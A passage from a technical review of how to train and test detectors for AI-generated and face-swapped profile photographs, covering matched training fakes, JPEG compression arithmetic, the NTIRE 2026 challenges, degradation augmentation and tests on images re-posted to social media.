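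A larger collection didn't have the same effect. The team trained the same network on about 8 million caption-based images from four generators. Its AUC was 0.990, the same as B-Free's without the last round of augmentation, but its balanced accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 95.2% for B-Free.

Park and Owens's result seems to contradict B-Free's because the two tested different changes. B-Free's large gain came from replacing captions with copies of the pictures themselves. Park and Owens kept using captions, and found it made little difference whether these came from the photographs paired with the generated images or from other photographs. Both results suggest that matching captions isn't enough, and the two approaches might work well together.

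### Matching the fine detail

B-Free takes about 3 seconds to make each fake and 259 hours to make the full set. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method, DDA, which made its 11,800 fakes in about 35 minutes.

1. Copy each photograph with Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder, without any noise-removal steps.
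2. Break both pictures down into patterns, from broad gradients to the finest stripes, and replace the copy's finest patterns with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the two pictures pixel by pixel:

   x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_copy

The blending ratio r is a random number between zero and a set maximum. If r is 0.3, a pixel with brightness 120 in the photograph and 130 in the copy becomes 127. The blended image is still labeled "generated".

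Step 2 is there because JPEG compression removes fine detail from photographs and the autoencoder puts some back, so a detector could learn to treat rich fine detail as a sign of a generated image. An existing detector flagged 93% of the plain copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a narrow band of the finest detail. The best setting replaced every pattern in the finer half of the range, either horizontally or vertically, leaving about a quarter of the copy's patterns. Halving a picture's width and height removes roughly the same fine patterns, so the trace that detectors learn from DDA may survive resizing better than most.

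Using DDA instead of plain autoencoder copies raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage, from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon. Cao and colleagues later measured 82.4% on Chameleon. All three benchmarks contain mixed images.

A detector trained on copies can also learn the opposite shortcut, that smooth pictures are fake, because the autoencoder loses some of the original texture. To counter this, *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) added blurred photographs to the training set, labelled as real, that had lost about as much detail as the copies. Without them, the false positive rate on slightly blurred photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%. For profile pictures, photographs with beauty filters could serve the same purpose.

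As a side effect, both methods also teach the detector to call a photograph of a real person "generated" if it has been through an autoencoder. In Pandey's tests, detectors trained on ordinary generated images flagged 15% to 25% of copied photographs, while one trained on copies flagged 98%. A holiday photo sharpened with an AI tool may therefore be flagged too. Chen and colleagues found that even some ordinary smartphone photographs look synthetic, probably because the phone's camera software enhances them with AI.

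### Dependence on one autoencoder

If all the fakes come from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the detector might recognise only that autoencoder. Pandey provides some support for this. The test involved no training and measured how little an image changed when an autoencoder copied it. At a 5% false positive rate, the generator's own decoder caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, while nearly identical decoders caught 7% to 42%.

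Trained detectors are less sensitive to the choice of decoder. When Pandey trained on copies from a different Stable Diffusion decoder, recall on the most affected generators changed by about 2 to 8 points. Cao and colleagues tested both methods on a wider range of mixed images.

| Test generator | Type | B-Free | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | diffusion | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| Infinity | autoregressive | 97.9% | 93.4% |
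| FLUX | diffusion | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 68.8% | 86.5% |

Infinity isn't a diffusion model, so the results on it are the best reply to the objection. The B-Free paper suggests that the detector does well on images from autoregressive models because these models compress images in a similar way to Stable Diffusion. If so, the detector transfers to generators with similar compression and may still fail on one that works differently.

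FLUX images are harder to detect, possibly because FLUX's autoencoder does less damage to them. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports the same difficulty and a weaker trace from the autoencoder, which stores 16 numbers for each position instead of Stable Diffusion's 4. But B-Free's developers reported 92.3% on their own FLUX images, so the test collection also makes a large difference. The same is true of BigGAN images, on which B-Free scored 91.9% in another collection.

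GANs are a more serious gap for profile photographs. B-Free's balanced accuracy was 82.1% on StyleGAN and 78.0% on StyleGAN2. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* that DDA averaged 90.0% on diffusion models but 72.5% on GANs, with only 60.1% on StyleGAN3. They made a second set of fakes by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and restoring it with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges pictures. Adding these to the training images raised the GAN average to 89.8% without lowering the diffusion average.

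The researchers had to train a separate adapter on each of the two kinds of fake and then combine the adapters, because training on a mix of both kinds gave a weaker compromise. The paper attributes this to conflicting training signals, but its evidence is thin, because the two signals were nearly unrelated on average and pointed in opposing directions in only 14 of 50 batches.

Switching to a newer pretrained model fixed most of the problem more simply. With DINOv3 instead of DINOv2, DDA alone averaged 89.2% on GANs, and the extra fakes raised that to 94.1%. So the objection applies mostly to older pretrained models. A builder who expects StyleGAN faces can also add some to the training set, since they are easy to make.

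### Real photographs from the platform

The real photographs should come from the site where the detector will run, because its users' cameras, crops and filters determine the false positives. However, some of those photographs may be AI-generated.

LinkedIn's team relied on accounts with a record of normal activity, and in the Twitter study popular accounts were presumed to have real faces. Both rules favour established users, so a detector might do worse on new ones. Upload dates are stronger evidence, because a picture uploaded before 2019 is very unlikely to be a StyleGAN face or the output of a text-to-image model. But old uploads come from old cameras, so if the generated images are all recent, the detector can learn to recognise old cameras rather than real faces. Making the generated images from the old photographs avoids this, because each copy keeps the look of its original.

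A few generated faces mislabeled as real do little harm in training. At the Twitter study's rate of one generated face in 2,000, a random sample of 30,000 profile pictures would contain about 15. Such errors matter more when a builder retrains a detector on its false positives. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 0.5% false positive rate would flag about 150 real photographs in that sample and 13 or 14 generated ones, so about 8% of the supposed false positives would be correct detections. If generated faces were ten times as common, the share would be nearly half. Someone should therefore check flagged pictures before adding them to the training set as real.

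### Face collections and their gaps

AI-Face, which Lin and colleagues presented at the 2025 CVPR conference, has more than a million face images labeled by gender, age and skin tone. It includes photographs, frames from face-swap videos, and faces generated by GANs and diffusion models. Anyone training a detector only for wholly generated faces would need to remove the video frames first.

The labels help find gaps but don't fill them. Many collections draw their real faces from the same few sources; *So-Fake* and *Community Forensics* both use FFHQ and CelebA, among others. CelebA's celebrities are mostly young or middle-aged adults with light skin. FFHQ has a wider range of ages, but most of its faces are roughly frontal. Neither records whether someone used a beauty filter. The first gaps to check for are therefore older people, people with darker skin, side views and filtered selfies.

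If older faces appear only among the real photographs, a detector can learn to treat wrinkles as a sign that a face is real. Adding older generated faces fixes this. Making AI-generated copies of the real photographs also works, since the copies have the same ages and skin tones, but it can't add people who are missing from the originals.

Checking for gaps in the training images takes many real photographs from each group. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, 200 photographs give one false positive on average, which is too few to compare groups. With 2,000, the average is 10, which is enough to notice if one group has three or four times the usual rate.

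### Adding a new generator

When a new generator appears, the builder should first check whether changing the detector's threshold is enough. If it isn't, the detector needs to be trained on some of the new generator's images. *Community Forensics* got useful results from about 30 images per generator, but it trained on the images from all its generators together. Continuing to train an existing detector on only 30 new images is much riskier.

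Training a detector only on new images can make it forget what it learned from earlier ones, because its weights change to reduce errors on the current images and nothing penalises it for getting worse at the old ones. Zhou and colleagues saw a large drop in performance after fine-tuning on a single generator, which shows the danger of training on too narrow a set of images.

The usual remedy is to mix old images, including real photographs, into every batch so that forgetting raises the training error. Afterwards, the builder should measure recall separately on images from each old generator.

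*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a continually updated detection system from the company BitMind. The system rewards outside participants for fakes and for detectors that catch them, and new fakes enter the competition within hours. An older version of BitMind's detector had an AUC of 0.842 on images from generators it hadn't trained on, and a newer version had an AUC of 0.902 on the same images. BitMind ran this test on its own product, and the newer version may have trained on some of those generators. The result supports regular updating but doesn't show how few images are enough, or how much of its ability to detect older fakes the detector lost.

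### A training set for profile photographs

The training set below is for a site that wants to find faces of people who don't exist and can have someone review the images the detector flags. The amounts are a starting point based on the experiments above and would need testing.

| Part | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40,000 | 30,000 recent uploads from established accounts and new ones that someone has checked, plus 10,000 from before 2019; about a tenth without a face |
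| Filtered photographs, labelled real | 5,000 | Some of the same photographs, slightly blurred or with a beauty filter |
| Matched fakes | 40,000 | One fake per original photograph, half made as in B-Free and half as in DDA |
| Generated portraits | 30,000 | 100 from each of 300 generators, including current commercial tools, with prompts that describe real profile photographs |
| StyleGAN faces | 10,000 | Several versions, cropped and zoomed as users might do it |

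Making the matched fakes would take about 18 hours at the published speeds. Some of them have no faces, so the detector can't learn that every picture without a face is real, as LinkedIn's detector may have done. B-Free's rule for replacing objects needs to change because it sometimes swaps a person for a random object. For portraits, replacing glasses, clothing or the background makes more sense.

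The builder should convert all the images to the same format and range of sizes, and apply random compression during training. Since there are more fakes than photographs, each batch should contain equal numbers of both. The builder must put a photograph, its filtered version and its copy all in the training set or all in the test set, or the detector will be tested on people it has trained on.

The test set needs images from at least one GAN, one diffusion model and one commercial generator whose images are absent from the training set. It also needs about 2,000 real photographs for each group whose false positive rate the site's operators want to compare.

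A site that allows AI-enhanced photographs should leave out the 40,000 matched fakes and use more generators instead. The detector would then probably flag fewer enhanced photographs, but its best threshold might vary more from one generator to the next.

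## Preparing a detector for compression, resizing and enhancement

Good training images help a detector little if the trace it relies on is lost before it receives the picture. Websites compress and shrink uploaded pictures, and some users run their portraits through tools that sharpen faces. The arithmetic of JPEG compression is simple enough to work out which traces survive it.

### What JPEG does to a trace

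A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour and usually halves the width and height of the colour part, which averages away the finest colour differences.

1. Cut the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and subtract 128 from every value, so that brightness runs from −128 to 127.
2. Describe each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient:

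   F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

The sum covers all 64 pixels, and f(x,y) is the brightness at column x and row y. The numbers u and v run from 0 to 7, with higher values for patterns that change faster across and down. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other values.
3. Divide each coefficient by a step size from an 8 × 8 table.
4. Round the result to the nearest whole number.

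To show the picture, a program multiplies each whole number by its step size and adds the patterns together again. The cosine transform loses almost nothing, but the information lost in rounding can't be recovered.

The standard brightness table, which applies at a quality factor of 50, has a step of 99 for the highest-frequency pattern. For a higher quality factor Q, common software multiplies the table by (200 − 2Q)/100 and rounds, which gives a step of 50 at quality 75 and 10 at quality 95.

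Suppose a generator leaves a checkerboard pattern with a coefficient of 12 on a patch of smooth skin. The pattern changes the brightness of any pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255, so nobody would notice it.

| Pattern | Quality factor | Step | 12 ÷ step | Rounded | After decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest frequency | 95 | 10 | 1.2 | 1 | 10 |
| Highest frequency | 75 | 50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
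| Slow change from left to right | 75 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The checkerboard is slightly weakened at JPEG quality 95 and disappears at quality 75. A slowly varying pattern of the same amplitude is unchanged at quality 75. JPEG compression rounds a coefficient to zero if its magnitude is less than half its quantization step.

In hair, unlike in skin, the trace can still affect the file because hair has fine detail of its own. If the hair contributes 20 to the highest-frequency coefficient and the trace adds 12, the total of 32 rounds to one step of 50, whereas 20 alone would round to zero. The trace only affects blocks where it changes the rounding, so a detector would have to combine weak evidence from many blocks to use it.

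*Penny-Wise and Pound-Foolish in Deepfake Detection* (2024) found that all the detectors it compared got worse as JPEG quality fell, but those that used pixel-level traces declined more than its own detector, which uses CLIP's features. LinkedIn's detector, which was trained on compressed faces, also coped fairly well with compression.

### Compressing twice, and shrinking in between

Saving a JPEG again with the same quantization table changes very little, because every coefficient is already a multiple of its step. Saving it with a different table leaves gaps in the coefficient values. If the old step is 10 and the new one is 6, the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 become 12, 18, 30 and 42, while 6, 24 and 36 hardly ever occur. A detector can learn to recognise these gaps, even though they come from how the file was saved and not from who or what made the picture.

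Cropping usually moves the grid as well, since only one crop in 64 would keep it aligned in both directions by chance. If someone trims three pixels from the left edge, the old block borders fall between the fifth and sixth pixels of each new block. The coefficients are no longer multiples of the old steps, so rounding changes them again, and the old borders can remain as faint lines.

Shrinking a picture before compressing it makes the loss worse. In a portrait 1,024 pixels wide, a trace that repeats every 8 pixels has a quantization step of 5 at JPEG quality 75, so a coefficient of 8 rounds to 10. If a website first shrinks the portrait to 400 pixels wide, the trace repeats about every 3 pixels, where the step is 20, and the same coefficient rounds to zero.

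Social networks may do more than compress a picture. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the network converts the file, shrinks it if it exceeds a limit such as 2,048 pixels, applies enhancement filters suited to the content, and compresses it as JPEG. A detector trained only on compressed pictures may therefore be unprepared for the enhancement filters.

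### Face swaps after compression and enhancement

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested public detectors on face swaps with known processing. Pirogov and Artemev, from the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 swaps with two widely used programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, and ran six detectors with their published weights. Only two detectors had an AUC above 0.60 on swaps from both programs, and a third did so only on SimSwap.

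They then compressed the swaps, shrank them to at most 128 pixels, or put them through GPEN, a model that restores low-quality pictures of faces. These are the AUCs for SimSwap.

| Detector | Unprocessed | JPEG quality 75 | Shrunk | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 0.955 | 0.855 | 0.386 | 0.777 |
| MAT | 0.797 | 0.881 | 0.830 | 0.763 |
| CADDM | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| RECCE | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
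| M2TR | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.517 | 0.549 | 0.629 | 0.202 |

SBI, the best detector on unprocessed swaps, looks for signs of blending, such as the border around the swapped face. It lost 10 points under compression and did worse than guessing on shrunk swaps. But MAT improved under compression, even though compression can't have added evidence of a swap.

This is probably because the researchers processed only the swaps, not the real photographs. If a detector responds to compression itself, its AUC then rises or falls depending on whether compression raises or lowers its fake scores. Pirogov and Artemev suggest that MAT and the FaceForensics++ detector scored compressed images as fake. On a website that compresses every image, this would cause false positives instead of raising the AUC. The table is good evidence that processing shifts these detectors' scores,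 but weaker evidence of how much of the signal it destroys.

Enhancement is harder to interpret. GPEN redraws the face with a GAN-based decoder, so an enhanced swap carries traces of a second model. The effect also varied with the source photographs: MAT's AUC fell from 0.988 to 0.356 on SimSwap faces made from everyday photographs, but rose from 0.490 to 0.825 on those made from celebrity portraits. The study didn't run any real photographs through GPEN, so a website can't use it to estimate how often these detectors would flag a user who has only enhanced a blurry selfie.

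### The NTIRE challenges of 2026

Two competitions at the 2026 NTIRE workshop, part of the computer-vision conference CVPR, are better evidence because their organisers degraded both real and fake images and the entries are much newer. The organisers had in mind both accidental damage and the processing people do on purpose to avoid detection.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect wholly generated images of any subject. Its dataset contains 108,750 photographs and 185,750 images from 42 generators. Gushchin and colleagues wrote the generators' prompts from captions of the photographs, and matched the two sets in size, shape and JPEG quality. The training images came from 20 open generators, while images from newer generators, including Nano Banana and Grok Imagine, appeared only in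 validation and testing.

The organisers degraded half of the test images. They applied between one and five operations in a row to each image, such as blur, noise or compression, at random strengths. The whole competition used 36 kinds of operation, and the mix changed between training and testing. In total, 511 people registered and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The table shows AUCs for six of the nine best entries.

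| Team | Place | Unprocessed images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 1 | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| Ant International | 2 | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 3 | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
| vincentlc | 5 | 0.9527 | 0.8730 |
| UESTC | 6 | 0.9729 | 0.8679 |
| ShallowReal | 9 | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

Even the winner rated a random generated image less likely to be fake than a random photograph in 2.8% of pairs after degradation, compared with 0.26% before. ShallowReal was almost as good as the winner on unprocessed images but far behind on degraded ones, so a detector's score on clean files is a poor predictor of its performance on re-posted ones.

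The other competition used face swaps and reenactments, in which a model gives a person someone else's expression, rather than wholly generated faces (*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026). The competition had 337 participants and 57 submissions on the final leaderboard. Teams received 1,000 degraded training images and could add public collections. They then had 24 hours to score 1,000 test images, and the organisers ran the top entries on another 1,000 that no team could access.

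ShallowReal won the competition, with an AUC of 0.9218 on the public test and 0.9168 on the private test. INTSIG came second, with 0.8901 and 0.8824. Ant International had the best public score, 0.9234, but fell to 0.8691 on the private test. The private test added another way of making fakes and two unusual degradations, and either addition could have caused the drop. The organisers didn't report an AUC for clean images, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from degradation.

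The top three entries in each of the two competitions all fine-tuned large pretrained image models and added training images to those supplied; five of the six used DINOv3. Most trained on random degradations, and four combined several models. The last of the 14 face-swap entries that Hopf and colleagues describe, with an AUC of 0.5999, kept a small DINOv3 frozen and trained a simple classifier on the supplied images alone. Frozen encoders did much better on wholly generated web images in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but this entry used a smaller encoder and very little training data, and it had to detect fakes that alter only part of the picture.

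Both competitions ranked teams by AUC, so the results don't show how many degraded photographs of real people a fixed threshold would wrongly flag.

### Random chains of degradation

The most common remedy is to damage the training images the way the web damages pictures. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (2026), from the team that came fourth in the face-swap competition, alternates JPEG compression and resizing up to five times. It also uses noise, blur, colour changes and overlaid text. The repetition matters because a single compression never produces a shifted block grid or the gaps left by two different quantization tables.

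For profile photographs, a chain could be shorter. The ranges here are starting points and would need testing.

1. Crop the picture at random, as someone zooming in on a face would.
2. Resize it to a random width between 200 and 1,024 pixels, with a randomly chosen resampling method.
3. Sometimes sharpen or blur it slightly.
4. Save it as JPEG at a random quality factor between 50 and 95.
5. Repeat the chain up to three times, and leave about a fifth of the pictures untouched.

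Real and generated pictures must get the same mixture of chains, or compression becomes a training shortcut.

If the site's users enhance their portraits, the processing chain should include face enhancement too. If the site allows enhancement and the builder labels enhanced photographs "real", the training set should also include enhanced generated faces. Otherwise, the detector may learn to treat enhancement as a sign of a real person.

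Degradation can also stop a program from finding the face. Hopf and colleagues report that the fourth-placed team reduced such failures from 15% to 1.8% with a series of repairs that included a face-restoration model. Locating the face in the repaired picture but scoring the original pixels would be safest, because restoration can add a generator's traces to a real photograph.

This kind of training adds no computation when the detector runs, but it can lower accuracy on clean images. The clearest example is still the 2019 detector of Wang and colleagues, which became much worse at detecting face swaps after training with blur and compression. In the competition, the entrant vincentlc distorted every training image and did slightly better than UESTC on degraded images, but its AUC on clean images was 0.02 lower. This is consistent with a trade-off, but the two entries also used different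 models.

In the general-image competition, Ant International tried to avoid the trade-off by training two models, one on distorted images only and the other on both clean and distorted images. Its system reached an AUC of 0.9972 on clean images, so heavy degradation in training need not ruin performance on them, at least for a very large system.

Some of the gains may not carry over to real websites. Teams could train with the organisers' own distortion program, and TeleAI-TeleGuard added three distortions after inspecting the validation images. That is sensible in a competition, but developers aren't given the program a real platform uses to process images, even though it covers a narrower range than the competition's 36 operations.

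### Clean and compressed copies of the same picture

A random chain shows the detector many damaged pictures without showing what the damage changed. Paired training gives it the same picture before and after. TeleAI-TeleGuard put both copies in each batch and penalised the model when its answers or features for them differed. Its loss was

L = classification error + 0.5 × difference in answers + 0.25 × difference in features

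PLADA, the method in *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts*, needs pairs for only part of the training set. Its developers worry that the edges between JPEG blocks resemble a generator's traces, so they train a CLIP model to ignore compression. One branch of the network learns to tell real from generated, and another to tell compressed from uncompressed. In the layers they share, training reverses the second branch's influence:

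change in weights = −η × (slope of real/generated error − slope of compression error)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of each update. The minus sign inside the brackets pushes the shared layers towards features that are useless for recognising compression. Only paired images go through the compression branch, so it can't use differences in subject to tell compressed images from uncompressed ones. PLADA also sorts each batch into four groups (real or generated, compressed or uncompressed) and pushes the averages of the real and generated groups apart at each compression level.

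Li and colleagues trained the detector on ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, and on compressed copies of 20% of those images. They tested it on images from 17 GANs and on eight sets from DALL-E and diffusion models, mostly of objects and scenes. In this table, "compressed" means saved as a JPEG at a random quality from 30 to 100, and the figures are average accuracy.

| Detector | GANs, clean | GANs, compressed | Diffusion and DALL-E, clean | Diffusion and DALL-E, compressed |
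|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring-pixel detector (2024) | 82.0% | 63.8% | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| QAD, an earlier method for compressed images | 78.6% | 71.0% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| Frozen CLIP with a simple classifier | 75.2% | 69.9% | 75.7% | 71.4% |
| PLADA | 80.4% | 77.4% | 72.0% | 71.4% |

On GAN images, PLADA is 1.6 points less accurate than the neighbouring-pixel detector when the images are clean but 13.6 points more accurate after compression, which is a good trade-off for web pictures. On the other sets, it is 3.7 points less accurate than plain CLIP on clean images and no more accurate on compressed ones. However, it ranks the compressed images better, with an average precision of 84.4 against 78.3, so a new threshold might recover some accuracy.

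The pairs may contribute less to accuracy than the name "paired training" implies. Adding only the four-group step to a plain CLIP classifier raised accuracy from 70.1% to 70.4%. Adding only the modified attention layers, which learn from the reversed compression signal, raised it to 77.9%, and using both gave 78.0%. Training ran on two consumer graphics cards, so the method is affordable, but it is built on CLIP, which newer encoders have surpassed. These results don't show how much the method would improve DINOv3, or how much it would help on portraits.

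### Imitating one platform

If a detector will run on a single website, its builder can copy that site's processing instead of guessing at it. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) did this for video in *Bridging the Gap*, with a program that works from a small set of uploads.

1. Upload some videos of a given resolution to the platform and download them again.
2. Read the new resolution from each downloaded file.
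3. Re-encode the original at that resolution with stronger and stronger compression, and stop when its data rate is no higher than the downloaded copy's.
4. Average the compression settings found for each output resolution, and apply them to as many other videos as needed.

The team tested this on real videos, face swaps and reenactments from FaceForensics++. Four ordinary networks trained on the original files missed many more fakes once Facebook or YouTube had processed them. Fine-tuning on imitated uploads recovered about as much of the lost performance as fine-tuning on actual uploads. For one reenactment method on YouTube, however, the imitated uploads helped less than actual ones with fakes but more with real videos. The researchers suspect that the fixed threshold of 0.5 caused this difference, which would fit a shift in errors from one class to the other.

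The estimates became stable with about 30 uploads per resolution. In a repeat with 2025 uploads, the imitation worked most consistently for BlueSky, where the team could upload every validation video. Facebook and YouTube limited the team to 50 videos per class, with at most 26 at any one resolution, and the results for those platforms were less consistent.

Still pictures should be easier in one respect, because a JPEG file contains the quantization table used to compress it, and a builder can read the compression settings from a downloaded picture. Resizing and sharpening leave no such record, so the builder would have to try several methods on the original and keep the one whose output is closest to the download.

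Imitating a platform's processing adds no computation when the detector runs, but it requires new uploads whenever the platform changes that processing. A detector fitted closely to one site may also do worse elsewhere. Montibeller and colleagues measured how much performance fine-tuning recovered on shared videos, but not its effect on clean ones, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. A picture that reached the site through a screenshot or another network will also have damage that the imitation lacks, which is a reason to mix imitated uploads with random processing chains.

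### Combining several models

An ensemble averages the scores of several detectors. This helps if they make different mistakes, for example because one uses finer detail from larger input images and another was trained on more heavily damaged images. Averaging can't recover a trace that compression has removed from the photograph.

The best ensembles need a lot of computation. MICV combined six DINOv3 models, in groups of four and two, and trained them for about 8 hours on 32 data-centre GPUs. Ant International's pair of models has 14 billion parameters and processes 2.21 images a second on one such GPU, including the time spent on several altered copies of each image. At that speed, one GPU would need 78 days to process the 15 million Twitter profile pictures that Ricker and colleagues collected.

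Reagvis Labs fit an ensemble of six smaller models into less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory by running them one after another, but its AUC on degraded images was 0.8603, well below the leaders'. The winning face-swap entry, ShallowReal, used a single DINOv3 model, with 600 million parameters in the whole system, and beat INTSIG's five models, which had 4.2 billion. During training, ShallowReal resized pictures to random heights and widths from 384 to 1,152 pixels, a form of augmentation that takes little compute. Neither competition tested the same entry with and without its ensemble, so it is uncertain how much ensembles help.

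A large site could run one smaller model on every upload and send only the highest-scoring pictures to an ensemble. If the smaller model forwarded 2% of those 15 million profile pictures, Ant International's system would process them in about a day and a half on one GPU. The ensemble could remove false positives, but it would never receive the generated faces that the smaller model missed, so the smaller model needs the same training on degraded images.

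## Testing on images that have been posted and re-posted

Platforms don't publish how they process uploaded pictures, so simulated damage is only as realistic as the researchers' guess. Researchers can avoid guessing by posting pictures on real sites and testing detectors on the copies they download, or by collecting pictures that other people have posted. Few of these tests used only faces.

### Faces shared on three platforms

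*TrueFace* (Boato, Pasquini and colleagues, 2022) was the first collection of real and AI-generated faces shared on social media. It contains real photographs and StyleGAN faces that were posted on Facebook, Twitter and Telegram. Detectors that did extremely well on the original images did poorly on the shared copies, and fine-tuning on shared images recovered much of the lost accuracy.

TrueFace is now dated, since it contains no diffusion images and the platforms have changed their processing. Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, repeated the test with newer generators and published results for each platform. They uploaded 20,000 real pictures, 15,000 StyleGAN faces and 25,000 diffusion images to Facebook, X and Telegram, once each. They worked out each platform's resizing rules, under which Facebook shrinks a face 1,024 pixels square to 720 pixels and Telegram shrinks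 it to 800, while X keeps its size and only recompresses it. The JPEG quality factor was 87 on X and 85 on Telegram, and on Facebook it ranged from 61 to 92 depending on the picture.

Six detectors were trained on unshared images, including StyleGAN2 faces and real FFHQ portraits. In this table, "80 / 21" means the detector caught 80% of StyleGAN2 faces and wrongly flagged 21% of FFHQ portraits as AI-generated.

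| Detector | Originals | Facebook | Telegram | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMID, a 2023 network trained with heavy augmentation | 100 / 0 | 85 / 4 | 93 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier | 94 / 5 | 80 / 21 | 88 / 7 | 91 / 7 |
| MISLNet, trained from scratch | 100 / 1 | 72 / 59 | 69 / 21 | 98 / 30 |
| Frozen ResNet-50 with a small classifier | 99 / 4 | 66 / 26 | 48 / 5 | 48 / 2 |
| Prompt2Guard, based on CLIP, no JPEG augmentation | 93 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 17 / 0 |
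| Neighbouring-pixel detector (2024) | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 |

Sharing on Facebook reduced detection the most overall. DMID was trained on StyleGAN2 images, which may be why it looks like the best choice here. It caught none of the unshared faces from StyleGAN3, which was not in its training data, while the CLIP detector caught 96% of them and at least 93% after sharing.

A test on images shared online needs real faces as well as generated ones, because recall alone can make a detector look better than it is. Facebook's processing raised MISLNet's recall on StyleGAN3 from 0% to 78%, but it also made the detector flag 59% of real portraits.

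X also provided a natural control, because it does not alter images of up to 768 × 768 pixels. The neighbouring-pixel detector caught 43% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 512-pixel images before and after they were posted on X. On the 1,024-pixel images from FLUX.1, which X does recompress, its recall fell from 86% to 18%. X's processing therefore caused the loss, rather than another difference between the shared and unshared sets.

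### Several apps, then a printer or a camera

Uploading an image once is a mild test of a detector. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) shared 10,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images two to six times each, about four on average, across eight platforms including WhatsApp, WeChat, Instagram and Tinder. They also made a "re-digitised" copy of every image by scanning a print or by photographing a print, a screen or a projection. The collection, RRDataset, covers wars, disasters, politics and everyday life, but they report no separate results for faces.

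They fine-tuned most of the 17 detectors on part of RRDataset and tested ten multimodal language models without fine-tuning. Each cell again shows the percentage of generated images caught, followed by the percentage of real images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Originals | After sharing | After re-digitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 94 / 4 | 93 / 5 | 64 / 4 |
| DIRE | 90 / 2 | 90 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
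| AIDE | 79 / 21 | 75 / 21 | 76 / 17 |
| SAFE | 98 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| The 2019 detector | 72 / 11 | 66 / 11 | 43 / 13 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 96 / 7 | 79 / 10 | 69 / 23 |

Sharing images through the apps did not affect DIRE's performance, but it missed almost all the generated images that had been printed or photographed. Evidently, a detector that handles compression well may still fail on re-photographed images. A photograph of a screen is, in a sense, a real photograph, with a camera's noise and lens distortion. A detector that looks for those features could reasonably call it real, but RRDataset counts this as an error because it labels each picture by its source. Li and colleagues call AIDE the most robust detector. Its scores did change the least, but it flagged about one real photograph in five as AI-generated throughout.

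Newer detectors still perform much worse on re-digitised images. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports recall of 76.7% on RRDataset's original generated images and 45.4% on the re-digitised ones. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current multimodal models, but one simple change to its prompts may still be worth copying. Prompts that drew attention to the effects of sharing and re-digitising raised its accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2% on shared images and from 73.1% to 78.6% on re-digitised ones.

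People had trouble with the copies as well. Among 192 participants, those who judged everyday scenes recognised 65% of generated originals, 47% of shared copies and 42% of re-digitised ones. After seeing a couple of examples, they recognised 66%, 66% and 63%, respectively. The gain suggests very fast learning, though some of it could come from practice on the first 120 pictures, since no comparison group went without the examples.

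### Four design choices tested on social media pictures

Pictures collected from platforms include whatever changes real users and sites made to them, but there are no originals for comparison. Konstantinidou and colleagues built such a collection, ITW-SM, from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. It covers all kinds of subjects, with 5,000 real pictures from verified accounts and 5,000 generated ones from accounts known for posting AI images.

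They retrained several detectors, varying one design choice at a time. The table gives AUC on ITW-SM for DMID, RINE and SPAI. RINE uses the intermediate layers of a pretrained image model, and SPAI learns the frequency patterns of real photographs.

| Design choice | Change | DMID | RINE | SPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Laboratory images only → plus generated images from Twitter and more photographs | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.98 | 0.79 → 0.98 |
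| Augmentation | Without → with | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.98 |
| Cropping | Centre → richly textured areas | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.98 | not tested |
| Pretrained model | CLIP → DINOv2 | not tested | 0.97 → 0.98 | not tested |

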